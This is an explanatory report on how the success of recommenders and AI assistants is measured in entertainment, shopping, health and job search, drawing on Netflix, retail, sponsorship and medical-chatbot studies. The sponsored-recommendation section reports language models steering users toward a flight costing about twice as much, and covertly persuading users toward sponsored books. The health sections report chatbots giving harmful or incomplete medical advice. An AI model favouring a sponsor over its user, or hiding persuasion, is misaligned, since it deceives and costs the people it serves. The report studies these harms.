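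BIT also asked people to guess how many babies are born in the US each day, after showing them a random starting number of either 100 or 50,000. The higher number raised the median guess by 24,000 among people without AI and by 2,000 among those required to use the chatbot. This is weaker evidence of better judgement, because the chatbot could supply the answer, which is about 9,900.

The fourth result went the other way. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle that included print. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription that was plainly worse than the bundle but had the same price. Without AI, the decoy didn't push people towards the bundle. The decoy effect was larger in the group that had to consult the chatbot. The chatbot's advice may explain this. In BIT's own testing, it sometimes described the bundle as a pricing trick when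 there was no decoy, but called it the most logical choice when there was one. People who took this advice would have acquired a bias that the group without AI didn't show.

The chatbot therefore helped most where it gave sound, relevant reasons, as in the hotel case, where it stressed that the library was better whatever people had already spent. But part of the 29-point difference may be sensible, because people who had paid only the deposit would still owe $270 if they kept the hotel, which is a real future cost. A smaller difference is also not always an improvement, since a chatbot that pushed everyone towards the same bad option would remove the difference.

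Uneven drop-out is a more serious problem. In the group without AI, 94% of people who started the experiment finished it, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. BIT found that people who left differed from people who stayed. If impatient people were more likely to leave and are also more prone to these mistakes, the chatbot groups would look better even if the advice had no effect.

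BIT then took the chatbot away and gave everyone new versions of the sunk-cost and decoy problems, about a cinema ticket and a gym membership. The groups no longer differed significantly. Any improvement in people's choices seems to have lasted only while they had the chatbot. This test came just a few minutes later, so it can't show whether months of use would weaken people's own judgement.

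## Why do success criteria differ by domain, and what are they in entertainment and shopping?

Evaluators need different measures in different domains. Four properties of a domain largely decide which measure fits.

- **How soon the user can judge the result.** If it takes an evening, a site can ask the next day. If it takes years, evaluators need an earlier measure that predicts the result.
- **Whether the user can judge it at all.** A viewer knows whether she enjoyed a film. A patient can't tell whether a tablet prevented a heart attack, so evaluators have to compare groups of patients.
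- **What a bad pick costs.** One bad suggestion in twenty is fine for songs and alarming for medicines. Where mistakes are expensive, the worst suggestions matter more than the average one.
- **Whether continued reliance is a good sign.** If it is, return visits count in the recommender's favour. If the aim is for people to manage alone, they may count against it.

| Domain | How soon can the user judge? | Can the user judge at all? | Cost of a bad pick | Is continued reliance a good sign? |
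|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Minutes to hours | Yes, for enjoyment | Usually an evening at most | Usually |
| Shopping | Days to months | Often for a chair, rarely for a skin cream | The price, less any refund | Only if fit and price stay good |
| Health | Days to years | Often not | Can be severe and permanent | Depends on the condition and the advice |
| Professional development | Months to years | Partly | Months of effort, or a missed job | Often not, if the aim is a skill |

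Success criteria vary more within shopping than within the other domains. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial language models to recommend skincare, which buyers can't easily judge before they pay. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor could overcome this with a rating less than 0.1 stars higher, but marketing text in an authoritative style, including invented clinical evidence, also worked, with an effect equivalent to about 0.17 rating points. A buyer who can't tell whether a cream works is unlikely to return it, so a low return rate would be weak evidence that the models had chosen well.

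Domains also differ in whether items can run out. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that a public ranking can raise average welfare when supply is unlimited but not when each item serves only one person. A film never runs out, so a list of the best films can benefit everyone who reads it. But if two travellers want the last two rooms in town, ranking one room above the other may affect who gets which room, but one traveller still ends up in each. Personal recommendations can make both better off if one wants quiet and the other wants a view.

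### What recommendations add at Netflix

Netflix subscribers pay a flat fee, and playing another title costs them only time. Without prices to show how much people value each title, researchers have to work from what people play. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used the viewing of about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025, when roughly 7,000 titles were available. Their model gives each title a value for each user:

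value = fit with the user's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance.

In the model, the user plays the title with the highest value each day, or nothing if that has a higher value. The model learns tastes from viewing histories, and the bonus depends on the title and its position on the homepage.

Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them anyway. To separate the effect of a recommendation from users' existing taste, the researchers compared users who looked alike in the recommender's data but saw different titles, partly because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn from the results. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films, and fewer from the others. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a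 correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

The researchers used the model to simulate simpler recommenders. Engagement here is the probability that a user plays anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when fewer titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
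| Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that Netflix used a decade earlier | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Even with random recommendations, 84% of engagement would remain, because people could still search for titles or continue a series. The actual loss would probably be larger, because the bonus includes people's trust in Netflix's suggestions, and they would presumably lose some of that trust after a few weeks of random ones.

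### Targeting and mere exposure

A title may get more plays because Netflix recommended it to the right people, or simply because it was on the screen. Zielnicki and colleagues separate these by comparing people who received a recommendation with average users who didn't. Suppose an average user has a 1% chance of playing a certain documentary without a recommendation and a 3% chance with one. Among the users whom Netflix targets, the chances are 8% and 21%. The difference to explain is 21 − 1 = 20 percentage points, and it has three parts:

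selection = 8 − 1 = 7

exposure = 3 − 1 = 2

targeting = (21 − 8) − (3 − 1) = 11.

Selection is the greater interest that targeted users already had before any recommendation. Exposure is the effect the recommendation would have on an average user, and targeting is the extra effect on the users who actually get it. For a typical Netflix recommendation, selection accounted for 51.3% of the difference, exposure for 6.8% and targeting for 41.9%. Targeting was strongest for moderately popular titles. The biggest hits appeal to nearly everyone, and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well.

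Only exposure and targeting, which together account for 48.7% of the difference, are incremental effects of the recommendation. The rest is selection, which would exist even if Netflix had recommended nothing. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 93% of the difference to Netflix's ability to find the right users, but that figure includes selection as well as targeting.

The model also gives a title the same bonus for every user. In the example, the recommendation roughly triples the odds of a play in both groups, and it adds more percentage points among the targeted users only because they were already more likely to play the documentary. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether some people are more easily swayed than others, which would matter for judging whether the extra viewing benefits them.

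### Two months of improvements

In the second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues used a randomised experiment to compare two groups among 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other received every update Netflix released in that period, including new model designs and changes in how much weight a play or a thumbs-up had in training.

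| Measure | Relative change with the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of each session's first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |
| Titles watched for 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |

These changes are small, but they come from two months of routine work on a mature system. Viewing also shifted from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

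It is less clear whether the titles suited people better. People watched more titles for half an hour, but the share of plays that lasted that long fell slightly, as did the share that earned a thumbs-up. The updates may have led people to try extra titles they were less keen on, which would lower both shares without making anyone's favourites worse. Aridor and colleagues tried to correct for this but could not tell whether the match had improved or worsened. Netflix also asks for a rating only after someone has watched for a while, so the ratings leave out viewers who were disappointed and gave up early.

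### When a larger share from recommendations is good

Aridor and colleagues consider it a success when a larger share of plays comes from recommendations. In their theoretical model, a better recommender more often finds the title a person would like best, and some people who would otherwise have watched nothing watch that title.

This is a reasonable interpretation for films. A viewer can tell fairly quickly whether she likes a film, and can easily stop if she doesn't. If she already knows what she wants, she can search for it, so a play that starts from the homepage suggests that she found something acceptable without searching. Total plays also rose in this experiment.

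However, the share can also rise when the service gets worse. Suppose people start 60 plays from the homepage and 40 from the search bar. If the service hides the search bar and half of the searchers give up, only 20 plays come from search, and the share from recommendations rises from 60% to 75% even though viewers have lost something they used. In the researchers' model, a stronger bonus would also raise the share, even if the recommender were no better at identifying what people like. A service might produce such an increase by making its suggestions larger or playing them automatically.

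An increase in total plays rules out the hidden search bar as an explanation but not the stronger push, and plays have the same weaknesses as other engagement measures as a sign of value. Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect greater welfare, but they make no precise claims about users' welfare because their model describes what people choose, not why. The bonus could come from learning that a film exists, learning that it is probably to one's taste, or just seeing it first. A viewer clearly gains from the first two. Netflix could find out more by asking a random sample of subscribers the next day, including those who stopped after ten minutes, whether they were glad they had watched.

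Outside entertainment, the share of use that comes from recommendations is a much worse measure. If the maths teacher starts every lesson plan from the site's suggestions, she may be saving time or losing the ability to plan for herself.

### How a better sale can be a worse purchase

When people pay for each item, the price becomes part of the result. Shops and researchers use several measures that can easily disagree:

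- The conversion rate is the share of visitors who buy something.
- Incremental sales are the sales that would not have happened without the recommendation.
- The return rate is the share of purchases that people send back.
- The price paid should include delivery and fees.
- Consumer surplus is the most that a buyer would have been willing to pay, minus the price paid.

Suppose a shopper needs a desk chair and would buy one whatever the site recommends.

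| | The chair she would have found alone | The chair the site recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Most she would pay | $120 | $130 |
| Price | $80 | $110 |
| Shop's revenue | $80 | $110 |
| Consumer surplus | $40 | $20 |

The recommendation raises revenue by $30 and cuts her surplus in half. Conversion doesn't change, because she buys a chair either way. She has no reason to return the recommended chair and might even rate it higher, since it is the better chair, though the improvement is worth less to her than the extra $30. But if she would otherwise have bought nothing, the same recommendation leaves her $20 better off. Incremental sales are ambiguous too, since a sale that is new to one shop may only have moved from another.

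Logs don't record the most that someone would have paid, so researchers estimate it from how purchases change with prices. This works best when prices vary at random. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, using films that people paid for one at a time. For half a year, a telecommunications company randomised the prices of recommended films and their positions on the television screens of more than 600,000 households. Higher prices put people off less when a film was in a prominent position on the left.

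A company can exploit this by putting the films that earn it more in prominent positions. In simulations based on the experiment, the recommender that maximised profit gave consumers 8.44% less surplus than the one that maximised their surplus, and for some sets of films the loss reached 28.7%. But the profit-maximising recommender was no worse for consumers than several common kinds of recommender, so ignoring profit does not guarantee that consumers do well. The effect of position on price sensitivity also weakened over time, which suggests that households learned that the films on the left weren't always the best.

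### Personalised rankings in shops

The best experimental evidence on shopping is fairly favourable to personalised recommendations. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov analysed a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some shoppers saw rankings based on their own tastes, while the others all saw the same bestsellers. Personalised rankings led people to search more and buy more. The researchers inferred from the rankings that the retailer gave some weight to profitability, but found that personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. Retailers may hold back from exploiting their customers because they want them to return.

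*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) provides evidence on what shoppers do after a purchase. Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, randomly turned off personalised rankings for some of 9 million consumers in 2020 and 2021. People with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a product and 2.3% more likely to buy from the same category again.

Fewer returns are good evidence of a better match. Repeat purchases are harder to interpret, since someone happy with her dining chairs may not need more for years. Neither measure would detect the problem with the $110 chair. The two studies may not be independent, because Zielnicki and colleagues say the retailer in the first was also Wayfair.

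Rankings have these effects largely because they determine what people look at. Using an experiment at the travel site Expedia, *The Power of Rankings* found that a hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked. According to *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings*, to maximise consumer surplus a site should promote products that are much better than they appear before anyone clicks on them. A ranking based on past clicks would tend to place these products low, because their appearance discourages clicks.

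### When sellers raise their prices

Such estimates can be too favourable if they assume prices stay the same. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, used Expedia data from 2013 to simulate what would happen if the site personalised its hotel rankings. Consumer surplus rose by 2.3% of booking revenue when prices were fixed, but fell by 5% once hotels adjusted them.

Suppose a traveller books a $100 room that is worth $120 to her, for a surplus of $20. A personalised ranking sends her to a $100 room that is worth $130 to her, and her surplus rises to $30. But guests who like their rooms more are less likely to book elsewhere over a slightly higher price. If the hotel raises its price to $115, her surplus falls to $15, less than she started with, although the room suits her better. This differs from charging each guest the most they would pay, because hotels raise the price for all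 their guests.

In Kaye's simulation, hotel profits rose by 4.9% and bookings fell by 4.5%. Consumers lost $1.90 for every extra dollar the hotels made. Booking revenue barely changed, so an operator that watched only its own revenue would have noticed almost nothing. A normal A/B test would probably miss consumers' loss as well, because both groups would see the same hotel prices.

These figures come from a model, so they depend on how well it describes hotels' pricing and travellers' searches. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* supports the mechanism, since it finds that personalised rankings can lead pricing software to charge more. The effect is probably weaker where a seller's customers come from many sites, because no single site's ranking then has much influence on the seller's prices. A site could check for the effect by tracking what people pay for comparable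 items over several months, or by introducing personalisation in some cities before others.

### Shopping assistants

AI assistants can increase sales, but higher sales don't show whether buyers benefit. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in online retail. In one comparison, AI raised spending by 7.5% among shoppers with few past purchases and had no detectable effect on those with many. Conversion in the first group rose by only 1.9%, so most of the increase seems to have come from larger orders. Inexperienced shoppers may have needed more help to find what they wanted, or they may have been easier to sell to. Return rates and the prices of comparable items would help distinguish these explanations.

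An assistant can rank every product correctly and still leave a buyer worse off, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical paper. Suppose a shopper values each point of quality at $25. Product A is 3 points better than product C and costs $30 more, or $10 a point, so she buys A. The assistant then shows her A and B instead. A is 1 point better than B and costs $20 more. A is still the better purchase, by $5, but its price now stands out, and she picks B. Because the assistant ranked A first, nDCG, which scores the order of a list, would give it a perfect score. An evaluation has to include what people choose from the shortlist as well as its order.

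### Sponsored recommendations

Sponsorship gives an operator a direct reason to recommend something other than the best product for the user. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2026 report that ChatGPT advertising had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue. These advertisements may appear below answers for people on the free and Go plans. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes clear labels and visual separation as the common pattern so far.

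Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen if advice included advertising. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias.

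| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

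Persuasion had a far larger effect than placement, and the labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. ChatGPT's separate advertisements are more like placement, so the 61.2% figure indicates the risk of a possible design rather than the current effect of its advertisements.

The researchers also offered people $1 in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people valued the books they had been persuaded to choose at least as much as others valued theirs. That may be right, since a fifth of a large catalogue probably includes something to suit most readers, but people chose between the book and the dollar just after hearing the chatbot's praise and before reading a page. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points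 in the persuasion groups. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance.

People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search engine, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. A satisfaction survey would have favoured the chatbot, but a better test would be to ask everyone a month later whether they had read and liked the book.

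The books were free, so people lost little by choosing badly. Sponsored products can also be more expensive. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a sponsor's. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. If a traveller would pay $500 for either of two equally good flights, steering her from the $200 flight to the $400 one cuts her surplus from $300 to $100. The sale still counts as a conversion and brings in twice the revenue.

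In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, but most travellers wouldn't know to ask for a table. An evaluator could use the same method to measure the harm, by giving an assistant identical requests with and without the sponsor's instructions and reporting the difference in price between its recommendations.

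Even careful proposals for testing assistants tend to put the seller's measures first. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) outlines an experiment that would randomly assign a shop's visitors to a general assistant that favours the buyer, the same assistant with instructions to sell, or a model trained for sales. The main outcomes would be purchases and revenue per visitor. Returns, complaints, unsupported claims and poor fit would serve as guardrails, limits that a successful assistant must not exceed. These would reveal problems such as a chair that breaks or doesn't fit under the desk, but not the problem with the $110 chair, because the shopper is happy with it and doesn't know about the one for $80. To detect her loss, the experiment would also have to compare what visitors in each group paid for similar products.

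## What counts as success in health?

Someone who rates an exercise plan after a week can judge only how pleasant it was, because they can't feel the benefit it is meant to produce, such as lower blood pressure a year later. How much people like an item is therefore a poor measure of its relevance in health. Among the items a person will actually carry out, the most relevant is the one with the largest expected health benefit.

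### Benefit times adherence

Health researchers call carrying out advice adherence. A simple score for a recommendation is

expected benefit = probability of adherence × benefit if the person adheres.

Suppose an office worker with high blood pressure asks an app for an exercise plan. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | Average rating after a week | Fall in blood pressure if he keeps to it (mmHg) | Chance that he keeps to it | Expected fall (mmHg) |
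|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run five times a week | 3.1 stars | 8 | 15% | 1.2 |
| Walk briskly after lunch | 3.9 stars | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Follow stretching videos | 4.7 stars | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

The walk is the best recommendation because people are more than three times as likely to stick with it as with running, and it has half the medical benefit. Ranking by medical benefit alone would put running first, and ranking by ratings would put the stretching videos first.

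Strictly, the calculation should use only the increase in probability that the recommendation causes. If 20% of such people would have started walking after lunch anyway, the recommendation adds only 30 percentage points, and its expected benefit falls to 1.2, the same as for running.

Low adherence is normal. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a World Health Organization report that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. Ambitious advice can also backfire. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that fixed step goals can discourage people, who then walk no more than before or even less.

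The simple score assumes that people follow a plan completely or not at all. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model someone who makes a series of decisions, follows the recommendation with probability θ, and otherwise does what they usually do:

actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × usual behaviour.

They prove that this mixture can be far worse than either behaviour alone, even if the person rarely departs from the advice. Suppose an app advises a patient to stop one blood pressure tablet and start a better one. If she follows each instruction with probability 0.9, independently of the other, she has a 9% chance of stopping the old tablet without starting the new one and a 9% chance of taking both. Either could be worse than ignoring the app. So the best advice for a patient who follows every instruction may be bad advice for her. A single instruction to ask a pharmacist to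 make the switch might be safer.

The score also needs a term for harm:

expected net benefit = probability of adherence × (benefit − expected harm to someone who adheres).

For a man with an undiagnosed heart condition, the expected harm of the running plan may exceed its benefit. If it does, following the plan more closely makes his expected outcome worse, so appropriate reliance matters more here than how often people follow the advice.

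Advice can also harm people by leaving something out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that family doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Following a system's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Patients don't know which test or warning they should have received, so they are unlikely to report an omission, and satisfaction ratings will probably miss most of these errors.

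### Near and distant outcomes

If the office worker follows the advice to walk, a wristband can record the walk almost immediately, but his blood pressure may take months to respond. Designers of health apps therefore distinguish a near outcome, such as a walk in the next half hour, from a distant one, such as fitness or blood pressure.

The near outcome is a proxy, and it can improve without any change in the distant one. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, give several reasons. The extra walking may be too little to matter, or the designers may be wrong about how one outcome leads to the other. People may also compensate. If the office worker walks at three o'clock because of a prompt and then skips his usual evening walk, the app will record a success even though he has walked no more that day.

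### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

Near outcomes appear quickly enough for researchers to run many small experiments on the same person. In a micro-randomised trial, software repeatedly randomises whether to send each person a prompt. The standard example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Its first trial lasted 42 days, and 37 of the 44 adults enrolled completed it.

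Each participant chose five times of day when a suggestion might be useful, such as lunchtime or the evening commute. At each of these times, the app suggested walking for a few minutes (probability 0.3), suggested a brief movement to interrupt sitting (0.3), or sent nothing (0.4). It tailored the wording to the person's location, the weather and the time. It sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving or was already walking, and participants could switch suggestions off for a few hours.

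The outcome was the number of steps a wristband counted in the next 30 minutes. Qian and colleagues explain that people might not have had time to act within five or even fifteen minutes, and that an hour would have included so much other walking that the effect of a one-minute movement would have been hard to detect.

Over 42 days, each person had 210 of these decision points. If all of them had been suitable for a suggestion, the app would have sent about 126 suggestions and stayed silent about 84 times. The effect of a suggestion is

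average steps after a suggestion − average steps after no suggestion,

using only the times when the app could have sent one. Because chance decided which times got a suggestion, the two sets of occasions should otherwise be similar. With only 37 people, a trial that gave half of them the app would have had little chance of detecting a modest effect, because people differ so much in how far they walk.

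| Type of suggestion | Extra steps in 30 minutes, at the start | Extra steps in 30 minutes, average over the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Either type | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%) |
| Walking | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%) |

Suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect. The effect of walking suggestions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the average effect of the two types together narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

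The effect faded quickly, probably falling steeply at first and then levelling off. If it had fallen by the same number of steps every day, an effect that started at 167 steps and averaged 35 would have reached zero late in the fourth week and then turned negative. It seems unlikely that suggestions to walk made people walk less. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) uses the HeartSteps data to examine whether the decline was a straight line.

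The average effect was also small. Three suggestions a day, at 35 extra steps each, add about 105 steps, or roughly a minute of walking, which would be unlikely to change anyone's blood pressure. The effect was much larger in the first days, at about 500 extra steps a day, so a one-week trial would have greatly overstated it.

People may have stopped noticing the suggestions, which Qian and colleagues call habituation. In a pilot, participants missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or a coat, so the team raised the average number sent from two a day to three. People may have seen more suggestions as a result, but they may also have been more likely to tire of them. The measured effect of a suggestion therefore depends on how many others the person has received. An app that sent one every other day might have a larger effect each time.

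Fading could also be a good sign. If the suggestions had taught people to walk at lunchtime, they would have started walking on days without a suggestion too, and the difference between occasions with and without one would have shrunk. A rise in steps on the occasions without a suggestion over the six weeks would fit learning, while no change would fit habituation. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because everyone in the trial had the app and a wristband, and these or better weather could also have got people walking.

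A micro-randomised trial is therefore good for deciding when to send a prompt but poor for deciding whether an app improves health. For slower outcomes, researchers usually need to assign each person to one version for the whole trial. Researchers used both methods to test BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery. Five times a day, they randomised whether each person received a suggestion to walk. They assigned each person only once to a method of setting daily step goals, because they wanted to compare average steps over 120 days.

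According to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, HeartSteps II extends the first trial to a year, which is long enough to learn whether suggestions still work after several months. But every participant gets the app after a first week with only an activity tracker, so the trial has no control group to show how people's fitness would have changed without the app.

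### How often researchers measure health

Most research on health recommenders measures neither kind of outcome. *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice* (El Miayar and Berrado, 2026) reviewed 136 studies from 2014 to 2025 and classified what each one measured.

| Main outcome | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as accuracy or ranking scores | 96 | 70.6% |
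| User-centred, such as usability or satisfaction | 7 | 5.1% |
| Clinical, such as patient safety or quality of care | 4 | 2.9% |
| A mixture | 29 | 21.3% |

Some of the mixed studies may have included a clinical outcome, so the share that measured one is between 3% and 24%. An early prototype can reasonably have only a technical test, and 36 of the studies described systems meant purely for research. But the other 100 described systems for clinicians, patients or consumers. Only five of the 136 systems were in routine use.

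*Health Recommender Systems* (De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues, 2021) covers 73 studies, all of recommenders for people without medical training. Of these, 34 involved no users and six were randomised trials. Only three of the trials measured an aspect of health (well-being, stress or blood glucose). The other three measured ratings of messages, use of apps and how accurately the software classified people.

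*Health Recommender Systems Development, Usage, and Evaluation from 2010 to 2022* found 29 studies that used accuracy measures, 20 that measured patients' acceptance or satisfaction, and no clinical trials. De Croon and colleagues found six randomised trials from an overlapping period, so the absence of trials must partly reflect which studies the review included. Both reviews found far more evidence about how well recommenders predict than about how they affect patients.

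*Health recommender systems to facilitate collaborative decision-making in chronic disease management* covers 45 articles and concludes that behaviour change is the main goal of these systems, but that few researchers have investigated whether they achieve it. Counting positive evaluations is also a poor way to judge whether they change behaviour. *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention* reports that 68 of 94 evaluations were positive, but the outcomes ranged from satisfaction to system performance, so a positive result could mean only that people liked the app.

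### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

Most recommenders already have the data they need to score items, but a medical chatbot depends on what the patient chooses to mention. How well the model does when tested alone can therefore be a poor guide to how well patients do with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford.

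The 1,298 participants, selected to reflect the UK adult population, worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine or their own judgement.

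| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | No worse than people using the models | No worse than people using the models |

Given the full scenario, the models could nearly always name the condition, but access to them didn't help people name it. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, describe three places where information was lost. People often didn't know what to tell the model, small differences in phrasing could produce very different answers, and the replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled to tell apart.

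Evaluators can find the largest loss by checking the conversations in stages. Suppose that, of 100 people, 80 mention the key symptoms, 70 receive a reply that includes the right condition, and 34 give that condition as their answer. The largest loss is between the reply and the answer, so the first thing to fix is how the model presents its suggestions. If only 40 had mentioned the key symptoms, the model would need to ask better questions.

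People scored about 60 percentage points below the models on naming conditions, but only about 12 points below them on choosing the next step. The next step matters more for health, because someone who goes to hospital in time may be fine without knowing the name of the illness. The models alone chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

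Participants were also reading about someone else's symptoms. A real patient could check whether their neck was stiff if asked, and would have a stronger reason to persist, but might also be frightened or in pain. The trial measured what people said they would do, not their health, and it could not show whether they would have followed the advice. In the AI Security Institute's trial, most participants said they had followed it.

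All three models date from 2024, so the trial is weak evidence about current chatbots. Most tests of newer models have not included members of the public. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to each of 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, other medical care and self-care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default in ChatGPT, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). But Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical tests nor simulated patients predicted the problems real people had.

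*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes tests closer to the point where those problems arise. Most medical benchmarks give the model a well-organised case, but patients come with a worry and an incomplete story. The proposed tests check whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and judges urgency sensibly when facts are missing. They would measure how well a model handles its side of the conversation, but not whether the patient understands the answer.

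A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while doctors watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging evidence about safety under supervision, but people at home have no doctor watching. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients made better decisions. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would test much more directly whether chatbots improve people's decisions.

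Some people already act on such advice. *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* reports a survey in which 285 of 2,460 people (11.6%) had put off or cancelled medical care because of advice from AI. The sample was fairly young and included many technology workers, so the share may differ in the general population. Whether each decision was a mistake depends on what was wrong with the person. Cancelling an appointment for a cold saves everyone time, but staying at home with the young man's headache could be fatal. An evaluation needs to separate people who needed care from people who didn't, because a single rate of delayed care combines good decisions with dangerous ones.

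### When the aim is self-management

Many health apps aim to help people manage a condition themselves, so the number of people who keep opening the app can be a misleading measure. In the review by De Croon and colleagues, by far the largest evaluation followed 8,057 users for 16 weeks and measured loyalty by weekly app sessions. The trial that measured blood glucose was small and didn't report how many people took part.

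Suppose two apps each enrol 1,000 people whose blood pressure is too high. After a year, researchers contact everyone, including those who have stopped using their app. The numbers are invented.

| After a year | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Still uses the app, blood pressure controlled | 250 | 150 |
| Still uses the app, blood pressure too high | 450 | 100 |
| Stopped, blood pressure controlled | 50 | 300 |
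| Stopped, blood pressure too high | 250 | 450 |

App A has kept 70% of its users and App B only 25%, but 450 of App B's users have their blood pressure under control, compared with 300 of App A's. If the two groups were similar at the start, App B is better. The logs wouldn't show which of the people who left had succeeded, as with the maths teacher who learns to choose techniques for herself. A third group without either app would show how many people would have improved anyway.

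Success would then mean that people keep walking or taking their medication, their blood pressure stays under control, and they know when to see a doctor. Whether they still use the app matters less, and the right amount of use depends on the task. Someone with diabetes who relies on an app to calculate insulin doses may need it every day, and stopping could be dangerous. The office worker probably doesn't need a daily prompt to walk after lunch once he has done it for six months.

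His app could test this by gradually sending fewer prompts to a random half of its established users and comparing both groups' total steps and blood pressure several months later. If the group with fewer prompts does just as well, those users can manage with less help. Some may want the prompts back in winter, when a walk after lunch is less appealing, and that shouldn't count as a failure.

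## What counts as success in job search and professional learning?

A job seeker can follow good advice and still not get a job, because the employer decides and usually hires only one applicant. To succeed, she has to notice a vacancy, apply, get an offer and then find the job worth keeping. Professional learning involves a similar series of steps, from finishing a course to getting better results at work. Evaluators of job search have an advantage because governments record who is in work and what they earn. Some public employment services have let researchers link these records to their website logs, so researchers can follow people from their clicks on the site to their later employment and earnings.

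### From clicks to jobs in Sweden

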